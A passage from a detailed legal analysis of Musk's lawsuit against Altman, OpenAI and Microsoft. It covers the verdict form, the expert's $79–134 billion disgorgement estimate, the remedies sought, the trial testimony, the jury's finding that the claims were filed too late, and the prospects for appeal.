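*Pretrial Order No. 1*, issued nine days earlier, had provided for nine jurors and no alternates. It gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases, and Microsoft eight. It barred any mention of a party's wealth unless the trial reached punitive damages, which the judge thought unlikely. The jurors did learn the value of Brockman's stake in OpenAI, presumably because the stake was one of the benefits Musk was suing over.

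### The questions on the verdict form

As the trial opened, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine* described the jury's task as deciding whether Altman and Brockman had "betrayed" Musk and the company's founding principles. The form the jurors took into deliberations was drier and began with timing. It had eight questions, according to MLex.

Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the questions most fully, but it gives numbers for only the first and third. The order of the other six in this table is inferred from the claims and defences the article lists.

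| No. | Question | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the charitable trust claim too late? | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation |
| 2 | Did Musk prove a breach of charitable trust? | The same three |
| 3 | Was the unjust enrichment claim too late? | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC |
| 4 | Did Musk prove unjust enrichment? | The same four |
| 5 | Was the aiding and abetting claim too late? | Microsoft |
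| 6 | Did Musk prove aiding and abetting? | Microsoft |
| 7 | Does laches bar the claims? | Those raising the defence |
| 8 | Do Musk's unclean hands bar the claims? | Those raising the defence |

Of the OpenAI companies, the form therefore named only the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation.

On the trust claim, the jurors would first have had to decide whether a trust existed. Gonzalez Rogers told them that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, and gave a gift to a hospital for "medical research on a particular disease" as an example of a specific purpose. Musk's account of the trust's terms had grown since the January ruling, which recorded two conditions, open source and nonprofit status. At trial, Local News Matters reported, he said he had given for the specific purpose of developing AI safely, as open source, for the benefit of humanity and not for anyone's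 enrichment.

That example is narrower than the one she relied on in January, a gift simply "to support medical research", which she used to show that a donor's purpose can match what the institution already does. A juror who heard the narrower example might reasonably have thought that a donor must choose some part of the charity's work, but Musk's stated purpose covered nearly everything OpenAI had promised to do. The instruction did not rule out a broader purpose, but it probably made OpenAI's position easier to argue.

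Laches and unclean hands are both equitable defenses. Laches requires that the plaintiff delayed unreasonably and that the delay harmed the defendant. It has no fixed period, so it can defeat a claim filed within the statute of limitations. Unclean hands defeats a plaintiff who has behaved unconscionably in the matter he is suing over. According to Law360, OpenAI argued that Musk had unclean hands because he had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival AI business.

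The defence requires that Musk's conduct relate directly to his claims, so showing that he is a competitor or had selfish reasons for suing is not enough. Recruiting OpenAI's researchers while he was its co-chair and main donor would have been fairly closely related to a dispute about whether OpenAI stayed true to its mission, but recruiting them years later for xAI looks more like ordinary competition.

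The form put timing before the merits. Under its instructions, if the jurors found the trust claim too late, they were to skip the question of whether anyone had breached a trust and go to the deadline for unjust enrichment. If they found that claim too late as well, they were to skip all the remaining questions, including those about Microsoft.

If the jurors answered "yes" to the first question, they were very likely to answer "yes" to the third, because the cut-off for unjust enrichment was a year later. If Musk had reason to know before August 2021 that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, he would ordinarily have had reason to know before August 2022 that it was keeping his money unfairly. He could have avoided that result only by persuading the jurors that the enrichment became unjust after the breach of trust.

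The jurors needed to answer only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). This spared them work that could not change the result. There was still a case for having them answer every question. The jury was advisory, so the judge had to make her own findings anyway, and the jurors' views on the conditions and the alleged breach might have been useful if an appeals court later disagreed about the deadline.

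## The money and other remedies Musk asked for

On 16 January 2026, the day after the summary judgment ruling, Musk told the court what he wanted if he won. His notice of remedies put the gains that OpenAI and Microsoft had made from his contributions at between $79 billion and $134 billion, roughly 2,100 to 3,500 times the $38 million he gave. Chat GPT Is Eating the World gives the figures for each company:

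| Company | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

In the notice, Musk gave no amount for Altman or Brockman. He also asked for punitive damages and an injunction, without specifying what the injunction would require.

### Why the demand was so much larger than the gifts

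Press reports, such as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), often called this money "damages". Ordinary damages make up for what the plaintiff lost, which in Musk's case would have been roughly $38 million plus interest. Musk instead asked for disgorgement, which takes away what the defendants gained. Suppose a trustee takes $1,000 from a trust and buys shares that rise to $100,000. Repaying only the $1,000 would leave the trustee with a $99,000 profit from the theft.

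The notice compared Musk to an early investor in a start-up, whose gains may be "many orders of magnitude greater" than the investment, according to The American Bazaar. The comparison is awkward because Musk donated his money, whereas an investor owns shares. The trustee example supports him better, although the profit in that case would normally go back to the trust.

Disgorgement covers only the net profit "attributable to the underlying wrong", so Musk's lawyers needed to estimate how much of OpenAI's value came from him. They gave the job to C. Paul Wazzan, a venture capitalist and an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group.

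### Wazzan's arithmetic

Wazzan calculated the OpenAI figure by multiplying the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share of that company. He then multiplied the result by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50 to 75 percent.

iAfrica, relaying a Bloomberg report, gives the company's value as $500 billion. A 26.2 percent share of that is $131 billion, and half of $131 billion is $65.5 billion, which is Wazzan's low figure. But three quarters of it is only about $98 billion. For the high figure of $109.43 billion, the nonprofit's stake would have to be worth about $146 billion, so Wazzan presumably used a higher valuation or a larger share at that end of the range.

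For Microsoft, he applied the same two percentages to the value of its stake. His figures imply that Microsoft gained about $102 billion to $128 billion. A 27 percent stake in a $500 billion company would be worth $135 billion. He may have deducted Microsoft's investment, but that was less than $14 billion, which is too little to explain the $102 billion figure.

Under this method, Musk's claim grows whenever OpenAI's valuation does. If the nonprofit still held 26.2 percent when the valuation reached $852 billion, the same steps would have put its wrongful gains at $112 billion to $167 billion. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) gave the total demand as up to $150 billion, which does not match the January notice. Local News Matters still gave $134 billion.

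### The four grounds for 50 to 75 percent

Everything depended on the third step, for which Wazzan gave four grounds. OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) attacked each of them.

Wazzan began with Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left in 2018. He called these gifts "seed funding" and thought they had mattered more than later ones. The cut-off makes a large difference. Musk supplied less than 30 percent of donations from 2016 to 2020, but by late 2017 he was complaining that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash. It is reasonable to value early money more highly, since a laboratory that runs out of money in its first year never receives later gifts, but Wazzan cited no study to support this view. When the defendants' lawyers asked when OpenAI had become established enough for gifts to matter less, he said it was "sort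 of a continuum".

The next ground was a draft table from 2017 showing who would own what in a for-profit company the founders were discussing. Musk's side said Brockman and Sutskever had proposed it. The founders never agreed on the shares, and according to OpenAI, the table assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the new company and become much more involved. He did neither. The table is therefore weak evidence of what his actual gifts were worth. It is also awkward for Musk, who is suing over OpenAI's turn to profit, because it lists his proposed stake in a for-profit OpenAI.

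Wazzan also relied on Musk's stake in xAI. He noted Musk's stakes in five companies but used only this one, the largest. Musk's lawyers argued, with some justification, that an AI start-up was a better comparison than a carmaker. But Wazzan did not know how much Musk had invested in xAI or whether he had an executive role there, and in any case a founder's stake in a business does not show how much a donor contributed to a charity.

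The last ground was everything Musk gave besides money, including his name, his contacts and his help with recruiting. Wazzan credited Musk with bringing in Ilya Sutskever and Durk Kingma, but admitted in his deposition that he did not know who Kingma was. Wazzan had not tried to value either man's work or determine whether anyone else had helped recruit them.

Wazzan never explained how these four grounds combined to give 50 to 75 percent. When asked how much of the range came from donations and how much from other help, he answered, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He had not calculated a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the employees, who he said would all "reside in the piece that's left over". This omission seems the most serious problem with the estimate, because judging whether one person produced most of an organisation's value requires some idea of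 what everyone else produced.

The defendants also objected that Wazzan had not divided the gains by claim or by gift. If a jury had found that only the assurances of late 2017 were wrongful, for example, it would have needed to know what the later rent payments were worth, which it could not have worked out from his method. He also treated every gain after the creation of the for-profit arm as a result of the wrong, without accounting for the effects of Microsoft's computers or the researchers' work.

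### Why the judge let him testify

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method. The defendants stressed that Musk had to prove his expert's opinion met this standard, citing *Engilis v. Monsanto*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision which held that there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony. They also cited two of Gonzalez Rogers's rulings in an antitrust case against Apple. In 2022 she had excluded an economist who "cherry-picked from a few data points", and in 2025 she had faulted a method that nobody could test or replicate.

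Bloomberg Government reported that at the hearing on 13 March 2026 the judge found Wazzan "not particularly persuasive" but indicated that she would let him testify. She was unwilling to exclude him based on "a five-page motion", according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. She also pointed out that without him "this trial is done", because Musk had no other evidence of damages.

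Her written ruling of 25 March, part of *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, says that she did not have to agree with Wazzan to let the jury hear his testimony. He had explained why each ground was relevant, cited financial literature and drawn on his experience of funding start-ups. She was not troubled by the lack of an accepted method, because Silicon Valley start-ups are hard to value and the facts were unusual. If he had picked convenient factors, that was a reason for jurors to give his testimony less weight, not for her to exclude it. An expert on damages may assume that the defendants are liable, and jurors who found only some of the gifts or claims valid could accept part of his evidence.

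Most of the judge's reasoning is conventional, but she did not fully address the strongest objections. The unusual facts may excuse the expert from following a textbook, but they do not explain why he gave his factors no weights. Citing several paragraphs of his report, she wrote that the record disproved the claim that he had failed to compare Musk with other contributors. She did not mention that he admitted in his deposition that he had not calculated anyone else's share, and she did not discuss her Apple rulings.

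Microsoft separately argued that Wazzan should have worked out which of its gains came from its own misconduct. The judge disagreed, because someone who aids a wrong is liable for the wrong itself. She relied again on *American Master Lease*, where the gains were profits on shares the defendants had bought.

The defendants also argued that Wazzan's OpenAI figure already covered all the wrongful gains, so adding a sum for Microsoft counted some of them twice. Gonzalez Rogers left that question until after the trial, writing that "Musk cannot double recover." The objection is open to doubt, since the nonprofit and Microsoft owned different shares in the company. The relevance of the nonprofit's 26.2 percent to Microsoft's profits is less clear, and the defendants said Wazzan had never explained it.

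### The change in who would receive the money

In January, Musk was asking for the money to go to him. Wazzan testified that all the wrongful gains he had calculated for OpenAI were the nonprofit's gains, and that some of its economic interests "would transfer to Musk" if he won. By Wazzan's figures, the nonprofit, which Musk said others had stolen, would have given him between half and three quarters of its stake in the company.

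On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up any award for himself and asked that all the gains, including Microsoft's, go to the OpenAI charity. His lawyer Marc Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of the case from the start.

OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush". Toberoff's account is hard to reconcile with what Musk's lawyers had told the court. They had argued in pretrial papers that ordinary damages would not compensate Musk for "the distinct harm he suffered". On 13 March the judge said to them, "So you're not seeking any other kind of remedy," and they did not correct her. In their defence, the January notice had mentioned an injunction, but Musk declined to say which orders he wanted when OpenAI asked.

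The new request suited the charitable trust claim much better than the old request did. A person who enforces a trust normally wants the property returned to the trust or wants the trustee to keep to its terms. The donor in *L.B. Research*, for example, asked the court to make UCLA honour the conditions of the gift. OpenAI objected that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had barred in May 2025. That objection seems weak against the trust claim, because a settlor with standing enforces the trust in his own right even though the charity gets the benefit. It is stronger against the unjust enrichment claim, which requires the benefit to have come at Musk's own expense.

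The amount was also a problem because the nonprofit was both a defendant and the proposed recipient. If all of Wazzan's $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion was already the nonprofit's gain, ordering that it be paid to the nonprofit would have changed nothing. Only the $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft would have been new money. Mekelburg and Burnson nevertheless reported that Musk wanted as much as $134 billion to go to the charity. To approach that sum, he would have had to take gains from Altman, Brockman, employees or other investors, which Wazzan had not calculated. Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion, more than Wazzan's highest figure for Microsoft.

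### The orders Musk wanted

Musk's April notice listed five orders that he would ask the judge to make:

- A permanent injunction holding the nonprofit and any for-profit company to safety-first development, open research and the broad benefit of humanity.
- The removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company.
- The transfer to the charity of all equity and other personal benefits that the two men had obtained from the for-profit business.
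- The transfer to the charity of all other gains from that business, including Microsoft's.
- The unwinding of the for-profit conversion and restructuring, which the notice called the most fundamental of the five.

The injunction would have put OpenAI under the court's supervision indefinitely. Any product release, fundraising or corporate deal that touched on the founding commitments could have led to contempt proceedings. Gonzalez Rogers had already objected to such an arrangement when Musk sought a preliminary injunction in February 2025, telling his lawyers that their wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

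OpenAI opposed Musk's request to remove Altman from the board by citing section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, which it said allows only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general to ask a court to remove a director. Musk was none of these, and the attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited. OpenAI's reliance on the section is a little awkward, though, because it had earlier argued that another section of the same code did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. Section 5223 also concerns directors, so it does not obviously protect Altman's and Brockman's jobs as officers.

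Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported that the judge abruptly closed a hearing in the case on 13 April and indicated afterwards that she might split the trial. After the split, she alone would decide how much money to take, from whom, and whether Musk could have any of these orders. To win an amount in Wazzan's range, Musk would have had to persuade the same judge who had found Wazzan unpersuasive in March.

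### What a win could have meant for the restructuring

Musk's lawyers relied on antitrust cases in which courts broke up completed mergers. The most useful was *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), where a federal appeals court upheld an order to unwind a merger even though the plaintiff was a private company that sued four years after the merger closed. So, at least under antitrust law, a court can undo a finished deal at a private party's request.

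Musk's own conduct made the request harder to grant. In 2024 he had asked the court to stop the restructuring unless the attorneys general approved it, and neither objected. He did not try to block the revised deal when OpenAI disclosed it in September 2025, or amend his complaint after it closed. His expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings. At the March hearing, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case", which helped keep their decisions from the jury. But a judge deciding whether to undo a deal that the two offices had negotiated could hardly have ignored those decisions.

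It is also unclear how far back an order would have gone. Undoing only the October 2025 deal would have brought back the capped-profit company. Musk wanted OpenAI to operate as a charity again, which would have required the judge to also undo the 2019 partnership, Microsoft's $13 billion investment, and the stakes of employees and other investors. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that Fortune (2026) said could come as soon as late 2026.

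The judge could have issued a narrower order that was easier to carry out, leaving the company intact but transferring some of the defendants' shares to the OpenAI Foundation to raise its stake above 26 percent. That would have addressed the complaint that insiders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, but OpenAI would have remained a for-profit business.

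## The trial, the verdict and the appeal

Gonzalez Rogers never had to decide whether to make any of these orders, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Jury selection took place on 27 April 2026. Over the next three weeks, six women and three men heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyers spent hours of that time on the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, which they used to attack his honesty. The testimony most relevant to the questions left open in January concerned the terms of Musk's gifts and when he realised that OpenAI had changed.

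### Testimony about the gifts

At summary judgment, Musk needed little more than his own word that he had attached conditions to his gifts, because the judge could not weigh his credibility. At trial he had to persuade a jury, which could decide whether to believe him. He testified from 28 to 30 April and conceded on the last day that no contract set out the terms of his donation. He was also combative with OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, complaining that Savitt's questions "are designed to trick me essentially", AP reported.

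Jared Birchall, who runs the family office that manages Musk's fortune, testified next and faced questions about restrictions on the donations. He was likely to know if anyone had put conditions in writing, but he does not seem to have helped Musk much. In her closing argument two weeks later, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", Bloomberg Government reported. A closing argument is not evidence, but Eddy would have taken a considerable risk in saying this if the jurors had heard Birchall confirm the conditions.

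Eddy's description was still too sweeping. Musk demanded a firm commitment to the nonprofit in a September 2017 email, and that email supports at least half of Musk's account of his terms.

Altman and Brockman told the jurors that the quarrel had been about control. They said Musk demanded it, stopped paying when they refused, tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla and then left it for dead, Daily Journal reported. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI to be "under the control of any one person" and that he felt Musk "had abandoned us". Their account gave the jurors another explanation for why Musk stopped giving. It does not rule out conditions on his donations, since a donor can want control and also want his money used in a certain way.

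Part of Musk's account made that explanation easier to believe. According to Daily Journal, he told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of the equity. People who object to a charity having a for-profit company do not usually complain about the size of their stake in it. Musk could reply that he accepted a for-profit arm as long as the nonprofit stayed in charge. But in that case, the news of such an arm in 2019 was not in itself a betrayal, and he had to explain what was.

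Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about his journal, including the remark that converting without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". Because the fraud claims were no longer in the case, the journal mattered mainly to whether jurors believed Brockman, who said the mission was his first priority.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May that Musk had never raised a concern with him that Microsoft's investments broke any terms or commitments. This testimony helped Microsoft, which could be liable only if it actually knew of a breach. Nadella knew by October 2020 that Musk was unhappy, but an investor who hears a public complaint that OpenAI is no longer open does not learn from it that OpenAI is breaking the terms of a gift. Musk had dealt with Nadella directly in 2017 and could have told him about any such terms.

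### Testimony about what Musk knew

Musk said the $10 billion Microsoft deal led him to conclude that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business valued at $20 billion, according to FindLaw. OpenAI offered evidence that he had known by 2021, and Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen repeatedly brought up Musk's September 2020 post.

Molo focused much of his closing argument on Altman and told the jury that the defendants could not win unless it believed Altman, Bloomberg Government reported. That may have been true of some of the trial, but not of whether Musk had sued in time. The best evidence on timing was emails Musk had received and a post he had written, so a juror who thought Altman a habitual liar could still find that Musk had sued too late.

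Cohen told the jurors that the dispute did not really concern Microsoft, and pointed out that the company had played only a small part in the trial.

### The verdict

On Monday 18 May, the clerk interrupted the remedies hearing to tell the judge that there was a verdict. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) gives the length of the deliberations as 90 minutes, while other reports give a little under two hours.

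The jurors answered two questions, both about timing. The American Bazaar gives a cut-off date for each of the three claims, and the dates match the filing dates of the lawsuit:

| Claim | Time allowed | Cut-off date | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2021 | None given |

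Reports differ on the last row. Daily Journal wrote that the jury also found for Microsoft because of the statute of limitations, and that the jurors never got past the first question on the form. Neither statement matches the form. Chakraborty writes that the jurors ticked "yes" for the trust claim and for unjust enrichment, then skipped everything else as instructed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), which reproduces part of the form, also reports that the jury answered only the timing questions. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim, as Local News Matters explained, not because it missed a deadline of its own.

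The jurors had to find only that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue before August 2021. FindLaw overstated this finding when it wrote that the jury had concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors did not have to find that he was actually aware of anything, and OpenAI's nonprofit still existed in 2021, as it does now. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) more accurately reports that jurors thought he had enough information years earlier to bring the case.

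No juror had spoken about the reasons for the verdict, according to mutesatechlink's *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026), so the public doesn't know which event the jurors thought should have alerted Musk. The same article reported that they had to decide whether he should have known, before 5 August 2021, that OpenAI was spending resources outside its mission or launching a for-profit affiliate. If the instructions were that broad, the speed of the verdict is not surprising. Musk had written to Altman about "the for-profit arm of OpenAI" in March 2019, so there was almost nothing to discuss about the affiliate.

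Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once. The jury was advisory, so she was free to reject it, but she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The remedies hearing then ended, before Wazzan had finished testifying.

### Why the same judge sent the question to trial in January

In January Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule that Musk had sued too late, and four months later she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" showed he had. The two positions are consistent because there could also be evidence that he had sued in time. In January the judge had to read every ambiguous email in Musk's favour, while the jurors in May could read the same emails however they thought most natural and could also disbelieve him.

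The claims had also changed. Most of what the judge wrote about timing in January concerned fraud, where timing depended on when Musk learned, or should have learned, that Altman and Brockman had lied to him. Musk dropped the fraud claims in April. Timing on the trust claim depended on when he had reason to know that OpenAI was departing from its charitable purpose, and a donor can see that a charity has changed course long before he has grounds to think anyone lied. Musk may have had good reasons to simplify his case, but his late discovery was easiest to defend on the fraud claims.

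The September 2020 post was also more prominent at the trial than in January, when the judge did not use it to assess the deadline.

By letting the case go to trial, Gonzalez Rogers made the eventual result much harder to overturn. If she had granted OpenAI's motion, an appeals court would have reviewed that decision afresh, drawing every inference in Musk's favour. This doesn't prove that the January ruling was right, and a stricter judge might have ended the case then on much the same documents.

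### Whether the verdict was a technicality

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He wrote on X that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" Molo made the same complaint to Daily Journal, saying that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust and that he thought the evidence on that claim was "quite strong in our favor".

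They are right that the jury did not reach the merits. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* lists whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission among the questions left open. James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who lectures on the use of AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that "the whole thing ended on a calendar". Musk's post is an odd way to attack the verdict, though, since he described the only open question as one of timing, and the deadline depended on dates.

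"It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," Savitt told reporters. He said Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor he could not beat in the market. OpenAI said the speed of the verdict showed that the lawsuit was an "after-the-fact contrivance".

That claim goes further than the verdict. The jurors decided that Musk sued too late, but not why, and they skipped the question on unclean hands, which was the closest the verdict form came to addressing his conduct. Savitt also said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", then called it a fact that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit organisation. The jury made no finding about the mission, and Savitt acknowledged at another point that the verdict did not resolve whether his clients had stayed true to it.

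Still, mutesatechlink argues that a deadline for suing protects people who make decisions and spend money in the belief that what they are doing is allowed. If a plaintiff waits too long, it says, undoing those decisions can cost more than he is owed. In March 2019, a successful lawsuit against OpenAI would have meant undoing a partnership that had around 100 employees and no money yet from Microsoft. By August 2024, Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and employees and other investors had acquired stakes. Musk wanted the judge to undo all of that. If he had reason to sue in 2019 or 2020, the defendants could fairly object that his delay had made the changes more expensive to undo.

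The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk also called the judge a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". The verdict was advisory, so the decision was hers, but Musk's lawyers had agreed to an advisory jury on every count, and all nine jurors voted against him. If she had wanted to stop the case, she could easily have ruled against Musk in January on standing, a question of law, but she ruled for him.

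Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk's remaining objection, that the result creates "a precedent to loot charities". A trial verdict creates no precedent, and this one concerned what a single donor knew. It does not stop California's attorney general from suing, and the state's Government Code gives that office ten years to bring an action to enforce a charitable trust. Musk's objection would be stronger if an appeals court held that a donor's time to sue starts to run at the first sign of a for-profit affiliate. A charity could then announce a modest affiliate, wait three years and transfer the rest of its assets when its donors could no longer sue.

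For OpenAI, the verdict removed the threat of a forced restructuring before its planned stock market listing. But Rubinowitz said that at the trial the company had left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently in the public record, and other people with complaints about OpenAI can now read it.

### Whether Musk has appealed

Musk promised on X to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Some headlines, including The Decoder's, reported this as an appeal, but The Decoder's article reports only that he announced one. It is unclear whether he has filed a notice of appeal, or whether Gonzalez Rogers has entered a written judgment on the three claims. xAI did file a notice of appeal against OpenAI in July, but in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*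 (2026).

Musk may have to wait to file the appeal he promised, because losing parties can usually appeal only from a final judgment, and a ruling that ends some claims is not final while others are pending. Under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can enter a separate judgment on the finished claims if there is "no just reason for delay". Molo said after the verdict that he expected to ask for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. If the judge enters a separate judgment, Musk ordinarily has 30 days to file. If she refuses, he has to wait for phase two to end.

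He has a fair argument for appealing before phase two. The tried claims concern gifts and promises, while most of phase two is about competition, so the appeals court probably wouldn't have to study the same issues twice. The main argument against an early appeal is that the whole dispute could settle, making the appeal unnecessary.

### What an appeal could argue

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the judge suggested Musk might face an uphill battle on appeal. The difficulty is that under Rule 52, the Ninth Circuit must leave a trial judge's factual findings in place unless they are "clearly erroneous". The appeals judges would not hear Musk or Altman testify, and they must allow for the trial judge's opportunity to judge the witnesses. If the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice of one is not clear error.

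The January ruling therefore works against Musk on appeal. In it, the judge accepted his argument that the evidence about what he knew supported competing narratives, which allowed the case to go to trial. But if a reasonable person could believe either narrative, the appeals court has no ground to replace the one the jury and the judge believed.

His chances are better on questions of law, which the Ninth Circuit would decide afresh. The most promising is what he had to know before the limitations period began. He says he did not discover the "true extent" of the wrong until 2023. Under the California cases OpenAI relied on, a reasonable suspicion is enough, but it is less clear what he had to suspect. A charity may lawfully own a business, so learning of a for-profit affiliate is not obviously the same as learning of a breach of trust. If the judge treated the launch of OpenAI LP as enough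 by itself, Musk could argue that she applied the wrong test. Because the jury's verdict was only advisory, he would need to show an error in her own reasoning, not merely in her instructions to the jurors. Even under a test more favourable to him, the September 2020 post might have started the three-year period.

Musk could also argue that the $10 billion deal in 2023 was a new breach with its own deadline for suing. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, the 2013 decision that Gonzalez Rogers cited in January, the California Supreme Court held that when a duty recurs, each breach can start a new limitations period. The customer in that case could sue over recent overcharges on a copier lease even though he had known about earlier ones for years. A trustee's duty to use property for its charitable purpose similarly continues over time. But the 2023 deal may look like a larger instalment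 of an existing arrangement, and whether it was a separate wrong is partly a question of fact. Even if Musk succeeded, he might recover only for what changed in 2023, not for the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology in 2019.

Two other complaints look weaker. Musk could argue that Gonzalez Rogers did not make findings of her own, as she was required to, and cite her remark that she had always said she would accept the verdict. But the usual remedy for missing findings is to send the case back for the judge to write them. He could also challenge her refusal to admit a former OpenAI executive's social media posts from 2024. Trial judges have wide discretion over evidence, though, and the posts probably would not have outweighed what Musk himself wrote in 2020.

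On appeal, OpenAI could defend the judgment on any ground in the record, not only the finding on timing. It could argue again that donors have no right to enforce a charitable trust, or that Musk gave up his interest in the money when it entered the donor-advised funds. The Ninth Circuit would have to consider part of the second argument even if OpenAI did not raise it, because a federal court must confirm that the plaintiff has standing under Article III. An appeal could therefore produce the ruling on donors' rights that the trial did not, and that ruling could go against Musk.

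### Phase two

Nine of Musk's and xAI's claims, most of them about competition, are still undecided, as are OpenAI's counterclaims over the $97.375 billion bid. They have not moved forward since April 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). The May verdict did not affect them because they rest on different events and have their own deadlines. xAI, which brings several of the claims, did not exist when Musk made his gifts.

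The judge has since appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate between the parties, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), published on 1 July. A mediator helps the two sides negotiate a settlement but cannot impose one. Proctor's assignment covers the antitrust claims, any other claims and counterclaims, and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". If the trial judge had not yet entered a separate judgment on the three tried claims, that wording would cover them too, and Musk could offer to drop his appeal as part of a settlement. By December 2026 it was not clear whether the talks had led to one.
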